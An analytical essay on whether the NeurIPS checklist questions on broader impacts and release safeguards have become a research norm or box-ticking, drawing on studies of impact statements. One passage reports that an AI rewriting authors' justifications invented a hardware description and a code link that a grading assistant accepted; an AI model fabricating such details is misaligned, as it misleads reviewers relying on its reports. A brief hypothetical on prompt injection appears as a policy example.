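# The Broader Impacts and Safeguards Questions in the NeurIPS Paper Checklist: Norm or Box-Ticking

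## Where the two questions came from, and what would make them a norm

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a yearly machine learning conference that peer-reviews and publishes research papers. Every submission must include a paper checklist of questions (sixteen in 2026) that authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a". Most of the questions cover topics such as reproducibility, licences and the treatment of human subjects, but two concern harm to the wider world. The broader impacts question is whether the paper discusses the societal impacts of the work. The safeguards question is whether the authors have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Supporters hope such questions will make thinking about harm a routine part of research, while critics expect authors to write a sentence in response and give the matter no further thought.

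NeurIPS can impose rules like these because computer scientists rely on conferences to publish their work, and those who want a NeurIPS paper have to accept its terms. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) notes that conferences are a primary venue in the field and that their reviewers judge whole manuscripts rather than abstracts. NeurIPS is also large, with over 9,400 full submissions in 2020, and other venues have borrowed from its checklist. ICML (2023), the International Conference on Machine Learning, based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist of the year before, and ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, drew heavily on the 2021 version. But these rules cover only papers, and a company can release a model without submitting one. NeurIPS also lets authors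 post preprints before review, so a model may already be public when a reviewer reads what its makers say about safeguards.

### From a 2018 proposal to a checklist

The idea of using peer review this way goes back to March 2018, when it was proposed by a group of researchers in the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a reissue of the 2018 text, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers described treatments without mentioning side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to do more than mention these impacts, and should support their claims with prior research or reputable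 journalism. As a first threshold for "reasonable", the group suggested any relevant harm that had already drawn significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues thought journals and conferences should still publish papers that would do more harm than good, but that a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or tenure, much as a plagiarist does. They expected the new rule to give researchers a reason to change the technologies they build. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, which they discouraged but still counted as an improvement on papers that "almost never consider negative impacts at all". So finding a lot of boilerplate does not refute them. The prediction that matters is that researchers would change what they build, and it is far harder to check.

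NeurIPS adopted a version of the proposal two years later. In NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, required authors to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and future consequences, good and bad. The statement didn't count toward the limit of eight content pages. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) referred them to Hecht and colleagues for the motivation, allowed "not applicable" for very theoretical work, and promised not to reject any paper on the statement alone. It also supplied a complete sentence for theorists with no foreseeable impact to report and partial sentences for everyone else to fill in, so formulaic statements were to be expected.

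The organisers' announcement of the broader impact requirement urged researchers to "think more broadly" about the methods and systems they develop, including nefarious uses and the results of failure as well as the benefits. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) found this too loose. The organisers had said little about whether they wanted to raise awareness, anticipate particular harms, catch unethical projects or make researchers take responsibility. Prunkl and colleagues argued that without a clearer purpose, nobody could tell whether the requirement was working. That seems right, and the unclear purpose is a large part of why people who have read the same statements still disagree about whether the exercise succeeded.

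Researchers immediately disagreed about the policy. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) quotes Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto, who thought it would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, called it a step in the right direction and rejected the view that only ethics specialists should do this work. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, conceded that the norms for these statements were "not yet well established" and expected them to develop over the next several conferences.

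In 2021 a new set of program chairs replaced the broader impact statement with the checklist after one conference. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they had read the feedback from the 2020 author survey, listened to a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how to write about it. The chairs therefore made societal impact part of a longer checklist, which built on a reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019. They put the new checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions before the last evening of writing.

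Three details of the 2021 change matter for everything that followed:

- Authors no longer needed a separate section and could discuss harms wherever they liked.
- The discussion now counted towards the page limit.
- The limit rose from eight pages to nine, and the chairs encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in using the space.

The extra page may have compensated authors as a group, but it gives no individual author a reason to spend space on harms. In 2020 a paragraph about surveillance didn't count toward the page limit. Since 2021 the same paragraph has taken space from results, and an author who writes nothing about harm can use the whole ninth page for experiments. Dropping the heading also made the practice harder to study, because readers now have to search for a discussion that might be two sentences in the conclusion. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook still requires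 no separate section and counts any discussion of harms toward the nine-page limit.

The safeguards question came later and does not appear in NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), the list in that year's template. Authors releasing a model or dataset answered questions about licences, consent and personal or offensive content, but none about misuse. By 2024 the safeguards question was number 11 of 15, and Goldberg and colleagues describe that year's questions as carried over from previous years.

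The two questions probably took their current form in 2023. NeurIPS (2023) adopted a Code of Ethics that April, and its clause on releasing high-risk models with "necessary safeguards" reappears almost word for word in the conference's guide to the checklist. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist at Northwestern University, quotes the 2023 impacts question in her blog post *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, and the wording matches the guide that now contains the safeguards item. However, NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) still refers to the impacts question as "1c", its number in the 2021 list. The date is therefore uncertain, though the organisers may have forgotten to update the page.

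Whichever year it was added, the safeguards question changed what authors had to report. They can honestly answer "yes" on broader impacts by writing a paragraph, but a "yes" on safeguards requires something that exists outside the paper, such as an access restriction, a usage policy or a filtered dataset.

### A norm, or a form to fill in

Many others shared Littman's hope for norms. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, their description of a workshop at that year's conference, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) took the new rules as a sign that existing research norms had failed to deal with the effects of AI research. A year later, in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) hoped to develop "appropriate precedents and standards" for the whole field, but none of these writers defined "norm".

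In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow, but only as long as they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough of the others follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the others think they ought to follow it too, and perhaps will penalise them if they don't.

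The conditions distinguish a norm from a moral conviction and from obedience to a rule. A researcher who would write about surveillance risks even if no colleague did so or cared has an admirable moral conviction. Someone who fills in the checklist only because NeurIPS will otherwise reject the paper is obeying a submission rule. That decision doesn't depend on beliefs about colleagues, and the behaviour should stop when the organisers delete the question. Such obedience becomes box-ticking when authors satisfy the form of the requirement but skip the reflection or action the organisers wanted.

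Box-ticking can itself become a norm in a field, with researchers expecting one another to supply one bland sentence and finding a full page slightly odd. So it isn't enough to show that researchers share expectations about the two questions, because what they expect also matters.

Bicchieri's account also suggests ways to test for a norm. One could ask researchers what they believe their colleagues do and would disapprove of, check whether the same people discuss harms at venues that don't require it, or watch what happens when a requirement lapses. The switch in 2021 came close to that last test, since authors who had internalised the practice would have kept writing the separate section. It was a harsh test, though, because one year gave expectations very little time to form, and the new page rule penalised anyone who continued.

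What researchers expect of their colleagues also depends on seeing what those colleagues do, and NeurIPS has changed its policy on what readers can see. The 2020 statements appeared in the published papers. In 2021 the chairs encouraged, but did not require, authors to attach the checklist to accepted papers. In 2023 the PDF did not include the checklist (NeurIPS, 2023). NeurIPS now says in its guide that it will publish the final answers with the paper. It also tells authors there that individual acts of transparency help in "developing norms", although that remark concerns admitting a paper's limitations, not its harms. Organisers in language processing addressed visibility more directly, suggesting in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that authors may think harder about answers that others can read.

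Publishing the discussions can also work against the organisers, because if most are empty, newcomers learn that empty is normal. Prunkl and colleagues had a related worry that a statement added at the end would lead researchers to see ethics as a "tick-box exercise". They cited UK Research and Innovation, the British public funder, which dropped a separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project.

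### Four levels of effect

Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the shortcomings and potential harms of their work. These goals differ in ambition, and a slightly finer ranking is useful for sorting the evidence. From least to most ambitious, the questions might get authors to answer, to write a real discussion, to change the paper, or to change the research or how they release it.

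Completed checklists show that authors answer the two questions, but they are weak evidence of a norm. NeurIPS rejects any paper without a checklist before review, so a full set of answers shows little more than that authors can follow instructions. Checking the answers against the papers would be more informative, since a "yes" can be false.

To check whether authors write a real discussion, somebody has to read the text and judge whether it names a harm that could plausibly come from this particular work, and says who would suffer it and how. The reader also has to compare the text with papers from before 2020 or from a venue without the rule, because some authors would have discussed harms anyway.

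Prunkl and colleagues describe an older British experiment in which a research council required nanoscience applicants to submit a register of environmental, health and societal risks. Very few applicants covered environmental impacts, none covered future societal ones, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In later interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who engaged more had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Thin answers can therefore come from not knowing how to do the task as well as from not caring about it, and these causes need different remedies.

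**Authors change the paper.** They might add a test for bias, or withhold a detail that would mainly help an attacker. Showing this requires drafts from before and after, and some reason to think the question prompted the revision. Goldberg and colleagues came fairly close for the checklist as a whole. At NeurIPS 2024 they let authors run papers through an assistant, built on GPT-4, that compared checklist answers with the text. They received 234 submissions and 78 replies to a follow-up survey, in which 35 people described specific changes they would make. In 40 cases authors submitted the same paper twice, and they tended to write longer explanations of their checklist answers the second time.

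This is encouraging but limited. The authors were volunteers, the study had no comparison group, and its designers say they cannot attribute the changes to the tool. Most of the fifteen questions are not about societal harm. A longer justification also doesn't necessarily mean a better paper, since the same team found that having an AI rewrite the justifications was enough to make the assistant more lenient.

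**Authors change the research or its release.** Hecht and colleagues give an example of how this differs from writing well about impacts. Someone who invents a system for distributing small paid tasks online could add a paragraph saying that minimum wage law should cover such work. She could instead redesign the system so that it no longer pushes pay down, which, unlike the paragraph, would change what workers earn. Evidence of such changes would have to come from project records or from researchers' accounts of choices they would otherwise have made differently, and those accounts are easy to embellish.

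The main reason to doubt that the questions change conduct is their timing. Prunkl and colleagues point out that authors have finished the research by the time they submit, whereas funders and institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects, step in much earlier. Hullman adds that researchers lack established ways of reflecting on consequences while they could still change direction. The questions can then alter a project only if researchers expect to face them the following year and plan accordingly. The safeguards question has a better chance of changing conduct than the broader impacts question, because authors who haven't yet published their model or data still have a decision to make about release when they reach it.

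A commenter on Hullman's post asked what evidence there was, after thousands of hours of work, that impact statements had done anything except pad papers. The commenter proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them and comparing the consequences a year later. This seems feasible, since the program chairs already run randomised experiments on the review process. The experiment would be a fair test of whether the requirement changes papers and perhaps releases, but a poor test of whether it changes what research people choose to do. Authors excused at the deadline would already have finished their projects, and both halves would have spent years in a field where everyone expects the questions.

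## What the questions ask, and which papers they exempt

NeurIPS words the two questions differently in the paper template and in its web guide to the checklist. Authors fill in the template version and may not modify it. NeurIPS (2025) directed authors to the web guide for help with their answers.

In the NeurIPS (2026) template, question 10 is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". Question 11 is whether the paper describes the safeguards already in place for releasing data and models with "a high risk for misuse". The template's examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, which are copied automatically from websites.

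Each question comes with guidelines, which authors leave in the paper they submit. The guidelines on broader impacts list harms such as disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions about particular groups, and threats to privacy and security. NeurIPS wants authors to consider what could go wrong when the technology works as intended, when it gives incorrect results, and when somebody misuses it. For example, face recognition could help a government track protesters when it works and lead police to the wrong person when it fails. A stalker could also misuse it to identify a stranger.

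Under the 2026 guidelines, authors who have named a harm "could also discuss" mitigations, such as restricting access to a model or publishing a defence along with an attack. A paper that describes a serious harm and offers no remedy therefore still satisfies the guidelines. In its 2023 advice to reviewers, NeurIPS said more firmly that submissions should discuss mitigation whenever they identify a negative impact.

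The web guide that NeurIPS had online in April 2026 departs from the template on several points:

| | Paper template | Web guide |
|---|---|---|
| Broader impacts question | Positive and negative impacts | Negative impacts only, "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" |
| Direct path to a harmful use | Authors should mention it if there is one | Authors should mention it if they see one |
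| Safeguards question | Whether the paper describes safeguards for data or models | Whether the authors have safeguards for models, with a note on scraped datasets |
| Justification | One or two sentences after every answer, even "n/a" | Optional |
| Meaning of "n/a" | A specific definition under each of the two questions | A general definition only |

The guide still has the 2023 wording that Hullman quoted, so NeurIPS probably just hasn't updated it. The words "if appropriate" were added later than 2021, since the question quoted by Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2021) had no such condition.

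Because of these differences, an author who follows the guide can decide that a discussion wouldn't be appropriate, answer "n/a" and leave the justification blank, while one who follows the template has to explain. The template should presumably prevail because it is the document authors complete, but NeurIPS doesn't address the conflict in either document.

### What each answer asserts

A "yes" to the broader impacts question means that the paper or its appendices discuss broader impacts. Authors have to say where, but NeurIPS sets no minimum length or standard of evidence for the discussion.

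Very little can be enough for a "yes", as Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, demonstrate. They study the kind of system behind many image generators, and prove limits on how far a trained model's output can stray from the data it imitates. They answered "yes" and pointed to a statement that reads, in full, "Our research is theoretical and raises no direct societal or ethical concerns." That sentence contains no positive impact and no negative one, so on a literal reading the "yes" is wrong. (This paper and two others discussed here are illustrations. They can't show how common any answer is, and a completed checklist doesn't prove that NeurIPS accepted the paper.)

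The obvious alternative, "n/a", is ambiguous because the checklist defines it in two ways. At the top of the checklist, it means either "not applicable" or "not available", the second meaning that the authors don't have the relevant information. Under question 10, it means that the work has no societal impact, which is a much stronger claim. An author who doesn't know what the consequences will be could choose "n/a" under the general definition, and a reader using the specific one would think the author was denying that there are any. The statement by Dupuis and colleagues rules out only direct concerns, but in the checklist they wrote that they had no societal or ethical concern about the work at all, which is closer to "n/a" than to "yes".

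The template doesn't define the remaining answer, "no", for broader impacts, but under the question on limitations it means that the paper has limitations it doesn't discuss. By analogy, "no" on question 10 would mean that the work has or may have impacts that the paper leaves out, and the authors should then explain why. This is often the most accurate answer for a paper whose effects are remote or unknown. But it is unattractive, because NeurIPS tells authors that "yes" is generally preferable, and they can change a "no" to a "yes" by adding one line that denies any impact.

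Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) answered "no" in *ModHiFi*. Their method finds the parts of a trained network that matter most for its predictions, which lets other people shrink the network or make it forget a category of images without the original training data. They justified their answer by describing the work as "foundational research and not tied to any particular applications", which is nearly the template's wording. Their "no" is more informative than the "yes" from Dupuis and colleagues, because readers learn at once that there is no discussion to look for. Whether their reason is good depends on how far the exemption for foundational research extends.

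### The exemption for foundational research

NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational and unconnected to particular applications. These papers can leave out societal harms unless there is "a direct path to any negative applications". The guidelines give two examples involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. Researchers who improve the quality of generative models may legitimately point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those with a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks needn't point out that it would help people train deepfake models faster.

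The two examples differ in what the researchers contribute, not in the severity of the harm, since both involve deepfakes. A better generator makes each deepfake more convincing, whereas a better optimiser makes almost every model quicker to train, including deepfake models. Under the general rule, authors "should" point out a direct path, but the wording for the generator is milder, describing this only as "legitimate".

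There is a good case for the exemption. The harms of an optimiser depend on what thousands of other people build with it, and its inventor knows little more about that than anyone else. If every paper on an optimiser had to mention deepfakes, they would all carry the same sentence and readers would learn to skip it. The inventor also has few ways to reduce the harm. A team can restrict access to an image generator, but anyone can use a published algorithm.

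General methods may have the widest effects, which is the case against exempting them. A training technique that the whole field adopts lowers the cost of every model, including the harmful ones, while a particular deepfake generator may be obsolete in a year. The exemption also applies paper by paper, so a hundred small gains in efficiency could greatly change who can afford to train a powerful model without any of the hundred papers mentioning it. And authors decide for themselves whether a path to harm is direct, when answering "no" saves them work. The 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues would have drawn the line elsewhere, because it started from harms that had already attracted media coverage, as deepfakes have.

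In *Know What You Need*, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) discuss broader impacts even though NeurIPS excuses papers like theirs from doing so. Training a large model takes a lot of memory, partly because the computer stores intermediate results for later use. A standard remedy is to discard these results and recompute them when needed. Ahmed and Oyallon save time by recomputing only the most important parts, about two-thirds of them in tests on a fairly small language model, with a small loss of accuracy. Their method is close to the guidelines' example of a generic optimiser, but they still answered "yes" to the broader impacts question and wrote three sentences about it in an appendix. They wrote that more efficient training saves energy but may also "lower the barrier to training larger models", including models for harmful or poorly governed uses. They saw no direct path to harm beyond this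 "generic dual-use effect".

By using an appendix, they avoided the trade-off with the page limit. Confusingly, the NeurIPS handbook applies that limit to discussions of harm but also allows them in supplementary material, where appendices have no limit.

Both sides can find support in those three sentences. They took almost no effort to write, and they raise a concern about access to powerful models that the deepfake examples don't cover. But they would also fit nearly any paper on efficient training, as defenders of the exemption would predict. Estimating the size of the effect would have made them more useful. Ahmed and Oyallon report that recomputing everything can increase computation by up to 33%, and their method skips roughly a third of that extra work, so the barrier probably falls only slightly.

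The guidelines also run counter to Ahmed and Oyallon's concern, since NeurIPS lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a possible *mitigation*. Presumably the idea is that cheaper tools spread the benefits of machine learning more evenly. But they also reach more of the people who would misuse them, and NeurIPS doesn't mention this tension.

Kashyap and colleagues have a weaker claim to the exemption than Ahmed and Oyallon would have had. "Foundational" here describes a practical method with many applications, which they clearly intend people to use. They published their code, reported an 11% speed-up over the best earlier method on a standard set of image models, and wrote that modifying networks can serve efficiency, privacy or safety. Those are positive impacts, which question 10 also covers. They also cite earlier research on bias in compressed models, the sort of fairness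 problem the guidelines list. None of this makes the paper dangerous, but they had plenty to put in a paragraph about its impacts.

The exemption probably does apply to Dupuis and colleagues. The guidelines use image generators as an example of a technology that may deserve a warning, so the subject is closer to needing one than their statement suggests. However, they analyse such models and don't offer a better one, and their experiments used small collections of images, such as pictures of butterflies and flowers.

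The exemption excuses authors only from writing about harms. According to the handbook, they should still consider any potential negative impacts of their work. But question 9 of the checklist asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" to the conference's Code of Ethics. In that code, NeurIPS expects authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research, for instance through the checklist, and makes no exception for foundational work. All three papers answered "yes" to question 9. On a strict reading, an author who anticipates a remote harm and leaves it out under question 10 has broken the promise made under question 9, though NeurIPS probably didn't intend this.

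### Who decides that a release is high-risk

NeurIPS does not define "high risk" in the template or in the Code of Ethics, so authors decide whether their own releases qualify. But the examples include pretrained language models, which range from small research models to the most capable systems. If every pretrained language model counts as high risk, a student who releases a tiny one has to describe safeguards for it. If only some count, authors need a threshold that NeurIPS hasn't supplied.

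An "n/a" on question 11 means that the paper poses no such risks. All three teams answered "n/a", but for different reasons. Ahmed and Oyallon wrote that they release no pretrained model, image generator, scraped dataset or other high-risk asset. Kashyap and colleagues wrote that they release no generative models or data. A reader can check both statements against what the teams put online. Dupuis and colleagues wrote that their research is mostly theoretical and that they don't believe anyone could misuse any of it. They are very likely right, but this is an opinion about danger, and a team with worse judgement could sincerely write the same thing.

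The question also covers only data and models, not dangerous techniques. Suppose a team publishes a new form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot will read, and releases nothing except invented test examples. The team could reasonably answer "n/a" because the data are synthetic, even though the danger lies in the method. Under the Code of Ethics, a team that exposes a security vulnerability like this one should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, but question 11 doesn't ask whether it did.

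A "yes" can cover safeguards of very different strength. NeurIPS accepts usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as examples. A team releasing prompts for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) could vet each person who requests them, or post them openly with a policy that users must agree to follow. Either would support a "yes", but only vetting would stop a determined attacker from simply downloading the file. For scraped datasets, NeurIPS asks authors to describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images, but its guidelines don't mention text.

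The template is also worded as if safeguards were already in place, but many authors won't release anything until after review, so their "yes" is a promise. NeurIPS softens the demand further by acknowledging that effective safeguards are difficult and that many papers don't need them, and by asking only for a "best faith effort".

Restricting a model need not count against a paper on reproducibility, which question 4 covers. The template allows authors to limit access to a closed model, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

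## What authors have written in response

The 2020 broader impact statements are the easiest responses to study because every accepted paper had to include one under a separate heading. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 and found that 185 papers, about 10%, had opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones, of which 74 were ambiguous. The other 90% of papers did not necessarily discuss harm, or even society.

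The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest had two words. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

The length of impact statements didn't always match the potential for harm. Statements in papers on computer vision, the field behind face recognition, averaged 166 words, while those in papers on language processing averaged 223, even without the GPT-3 paper.

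Theorists were officially allowed to decline to write an impact statement, but 75% of papers in the theory category included some attempt at one. Ashurst and colleagues see this as a sign of reflection. It could also be caution, since the statement didn't count toward the page limit and few authors knew how reviewers would react if they declined.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is the best source on what the statements say. Nanayakkara coded a random sample of 300 statements by theme, and the three researchers met periodically to review the categories. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30% of statements, followed by bias or fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only about 6% mentioned jobs, and about 6% mentioned misinformation or other effects on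 the media. Several of the most common themes are technical strengths, and authors often presented a faster method as good in itself, without saying how it would affect anyone outside the field.

The best statements were specific. One team with an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers warned that it might encourage automated calls and texts that would displace those workers. Others included a token caveat. A team working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, described the benefits and then noted that any such method might be used for military purposes.

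Nearly two-thirds of the 300 statements mentioned who might be affected, but this includes authors who named only a field, such as healthcare, or who expected to help other researchers. About 31% recommended a way to avoid harm, and roughly a quarter of those didn't identify who should act on it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study of influential machine learning papers, which found explicit discussion of societal benefits or harms to be "extremely rare". Influential papers aren't a random sample of the field, but the contrast with what authors wrote under the requirement is large enough to suggest that it made many of them discuss subjects they would otherwise have left out.

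Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers reached through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. About three-quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of these, 84% had written the broader impact statement without help from outside the team, and the vast majority had spent less than two hours on it. More than 75% believed that the statements had not affected the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. One respondent said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," while some supporters of the requirement said that the thought process was the most valuable part.

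The respondents volunteered, so people with strong opinions are probably over-represented and the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for the whole conference. Spending two hours on a statement isn't necessarily a bad sign either, since an author who has already thought about the consequences can write seven good sentences in that time. But Nanayakkara and colleagues judged from the text that most authors had written their statements near the end of the project, perhaps because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was already well advanced.

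### The drop in 2021

After the checklist replaced the broader impact statement, most papers no longer discussed societal impact. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the accepted papers of 2021, including appendices, and found such a discussion in 768 of 2,334, or 32.9%, compared with 90% in 2020.

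Part of the gap could come from how researchers detected the discussions. In 2020, they could look for a heading. For 2021, Liu and colleagues used a program that searched for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from there to the next section heading. The program would miss a paragraph about surveillance that used none of the five phrases. To check for this, they read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions.

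A check of 12 papers is small. If the program had missed a discussion in 22% of those papers, a sample of 12 would still include none of the missed discussions about one time in twenty. Roughly 350 more papers would then have a discussion, and the true share for 2021 would be about 48%.

Some papers discuss broader impacts without giving them a dedicated section. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had the language model Gemini 3 Flash fill in the checklist for about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers. The model often answered "no" on broader impacts when a paper lacked a section with that title, although human readers had found societal effects discussed in several places.

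The 2020 figure is too high for this comparison because it includes statements that list only benefits, whereas the 2021 question was about negative impacts. Ashurst and colleagues found a synonym for "negative" in 80% of the 2020 statements, though they call their word counts a crude proxy. Using 80% for 2020 and 48% for 2021 still gives a drop of about 30 percentage points, so the fall is almost certainly real, but its size is uncertain.

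It is also unclear why authors stopped writing broader impact statements, because NeurIPS dropped the requirement, the separate section and the space that didn't count toward the page limit all at once. Authors may have stopped because they no longer had to write anything, because they no longer had an empty heading to remind them, or because they wanted the space for experiments.

There is a little evidence on whether the page limit discouraged authors from discussing impacts. In 2021, 81% of the papers that discussed impacts did so in the main text, so the limit didn't deter everyone. The median main-text discussion that year was 113 words long. The median in 2020 was 138 words, even with the two-word refusals included. These figures leave out the authors who wrote nothing, whom the page limit would have deterred most.

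The drop suggests that most authors who wrote statements in 2020 did so because they had to, and that no norm had formed within a year. But the checklist still asked every author about harm, so 33% isn't the rate at which they would discuss it unprompted. The share of authors who thought about harms may also have fallen less than the share who wrote about them. An author who considered the harms, found none worth writing about and answered "no" had done some of what the organisers wanted, but wouldn't be counted.

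There is little sign that the remaining discussions are better, even though authors with nothing to say could now leave the subject out. Liu and colleagues coded a random sample of 231. Authors wrote about positive impacts in 36% of these statements, despite the instruction to focus on negative ones, and in 8% they wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. In 14% they described what a malicious user might do, usually with familiar examples such as deepfakes and surveillance.

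Many authors left the problem to others. Some told practitioners to take care, without saying how, and some left the matter to future research. Others argued that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones. That is often true of a single paper, but if everyone in the subfield argues this, nobody takes responsibility for the shared problems.

Only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed a mitigation, and only five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. The program found no statement in two-thirds of papers, so these figures work out to about 4% and under 1% of all accepted papers. Some proposals did little more than express a hope. One team feared that others could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote that it "should be ensured" that nobody would put the algorithm to harmful use.

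The question may have had little influence even on the mitigations that authors implemented. One team was concerned about the energy needed to train transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and offered as a remedy its own approximation algorithm, which needs far less computation. If the paper was about that algorithm from the start, the team had relabelled its contribution as a mitigation, and the question had not changed the work.

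The 31% of 2020 statements with a recommendation includes general advice to practitioners, which Liu and colleagues put in a separate category. The difference between that figure and this 11% therefore does not show that mitigation became rarer.

### Answers to the later checklist

The best available evidence of how NeurIPS authors answer the current two questions comes from volunteers who tried the AI checklist assistant in 2024. They answered "yes" to most of the fifteen questions, but Goldberg and colleagues report, without giving percentages, that a significant portion chose "n/a" on broader impacts and on safeguards. Frequent "n/a" answers on safeguards are unsurprising, because many teams release nothing that anyone could misuse. They are more striking on broader impacts, where "n/a" means that the work has no societal impact.

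The assistant's verdicts do little to help judge these answers. It marked at least eight of the fifteen answers in every submission as needing improvement, and 14 of the 52 authors who described problems with it said it was too strict.

The resubmissions are more informative. Authors put 40 papers through the assistant twice, and in three cases they changed the answer on impacts from "n/a" to "yes". They may have written a new paragraph or realised that an existing one qualified. Goldberg and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 had started with "n/a", so we can't calculate a success rate. Still, the changes suggest that a prompt can get some authors to reconsider.

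In the follow-up survey, 14 authors planned to improve their checklist justifications, compared with 6 who planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. Five said they received useful feedback but had no room to act on it, which again suggests that the page limit matters.

NeurIPS (2024) reports that when an AI rewrote the justifications, the assistant graded them more leniently, raising scores on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting AI invented a description of hardware and a link to a code repository, and the assistant accepted both.

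Authors can answer one question honestly and specifically and still fill in the checklist carelessly. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, answers "yes" on broader impacts and names two dangers: researchers might game the system through "citation farming", and people might rely too heavily on automated scores. It recommends human oversight. This answer is much more useful than the one-sentence denial from Dupuis and colleagues. But it contradicts the team's answer to the previous question, on the Code of Ethics, which says they identified no negative societal impacts.

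Nobody seems to have counted how NeurIPS authors answered the two questions from 2024 to 2026, so it is unclear how common either kind of answer is. A count should be possible, because the conference's policy is to publish the final checklists.

A second Delft thesis, Simeonova's *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers* (2026), comes close to measuring how many answers are adequate but does not give a number. The researchers removed the authors' checklist answers from 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers from the same project, then had five annotators and Gemini 3 Flash fill in the checklist again. The model and the annotators agreed on the broader impacts question for 60% of the papers. The annotators thought fewer papers needed a discussion than the model did, but they expected those papers to cover both positive and negative effects, while the model accepted brief remarks. Anyone who counts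 adequate answers will first have to settle this disagreement.

Simeonova reports that the model and the annotators agreed on safeguards for 85% of papers, but that Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38. Together, these figures imply that the two would have agreed on about 76% of papers by chance. Chance agreement can be that high only if one answer dominated, most likely "n/a".

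### A full count from language processing

A much larger set of answers exists for EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, whose checklist is partly based on the NeurIPS one. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted the published checklists of all 3,214 papers in the two largest tracks of EMNLP 2025. They used an AI model to read the checklists and found three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

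The nearest equivalent to the broader impacts question is whether the authors discussed "any potential risks" of their work. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks or social impacts. That wording is too strong, because the figure appears to combine "no" and "n/a" answers. They examined 223 justifications for a "no" from the main track's 1,809 papers, or about 12%, so around 41% must have answered "n/a".

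As at NeurIPS, "n/a" is the only answer that comes close to a dismissal, and even that may be correct for a paper on a topic such as the grammar of an extinct language. It is safer to say that 53% of authors did not report discussing risks.

The remaining 47% doesn't measure real discussion either, because Jinnath and Zhao came across papers that answered "yes" but pointed to a limitations section containing only technical details. They didn't count how often this happened.

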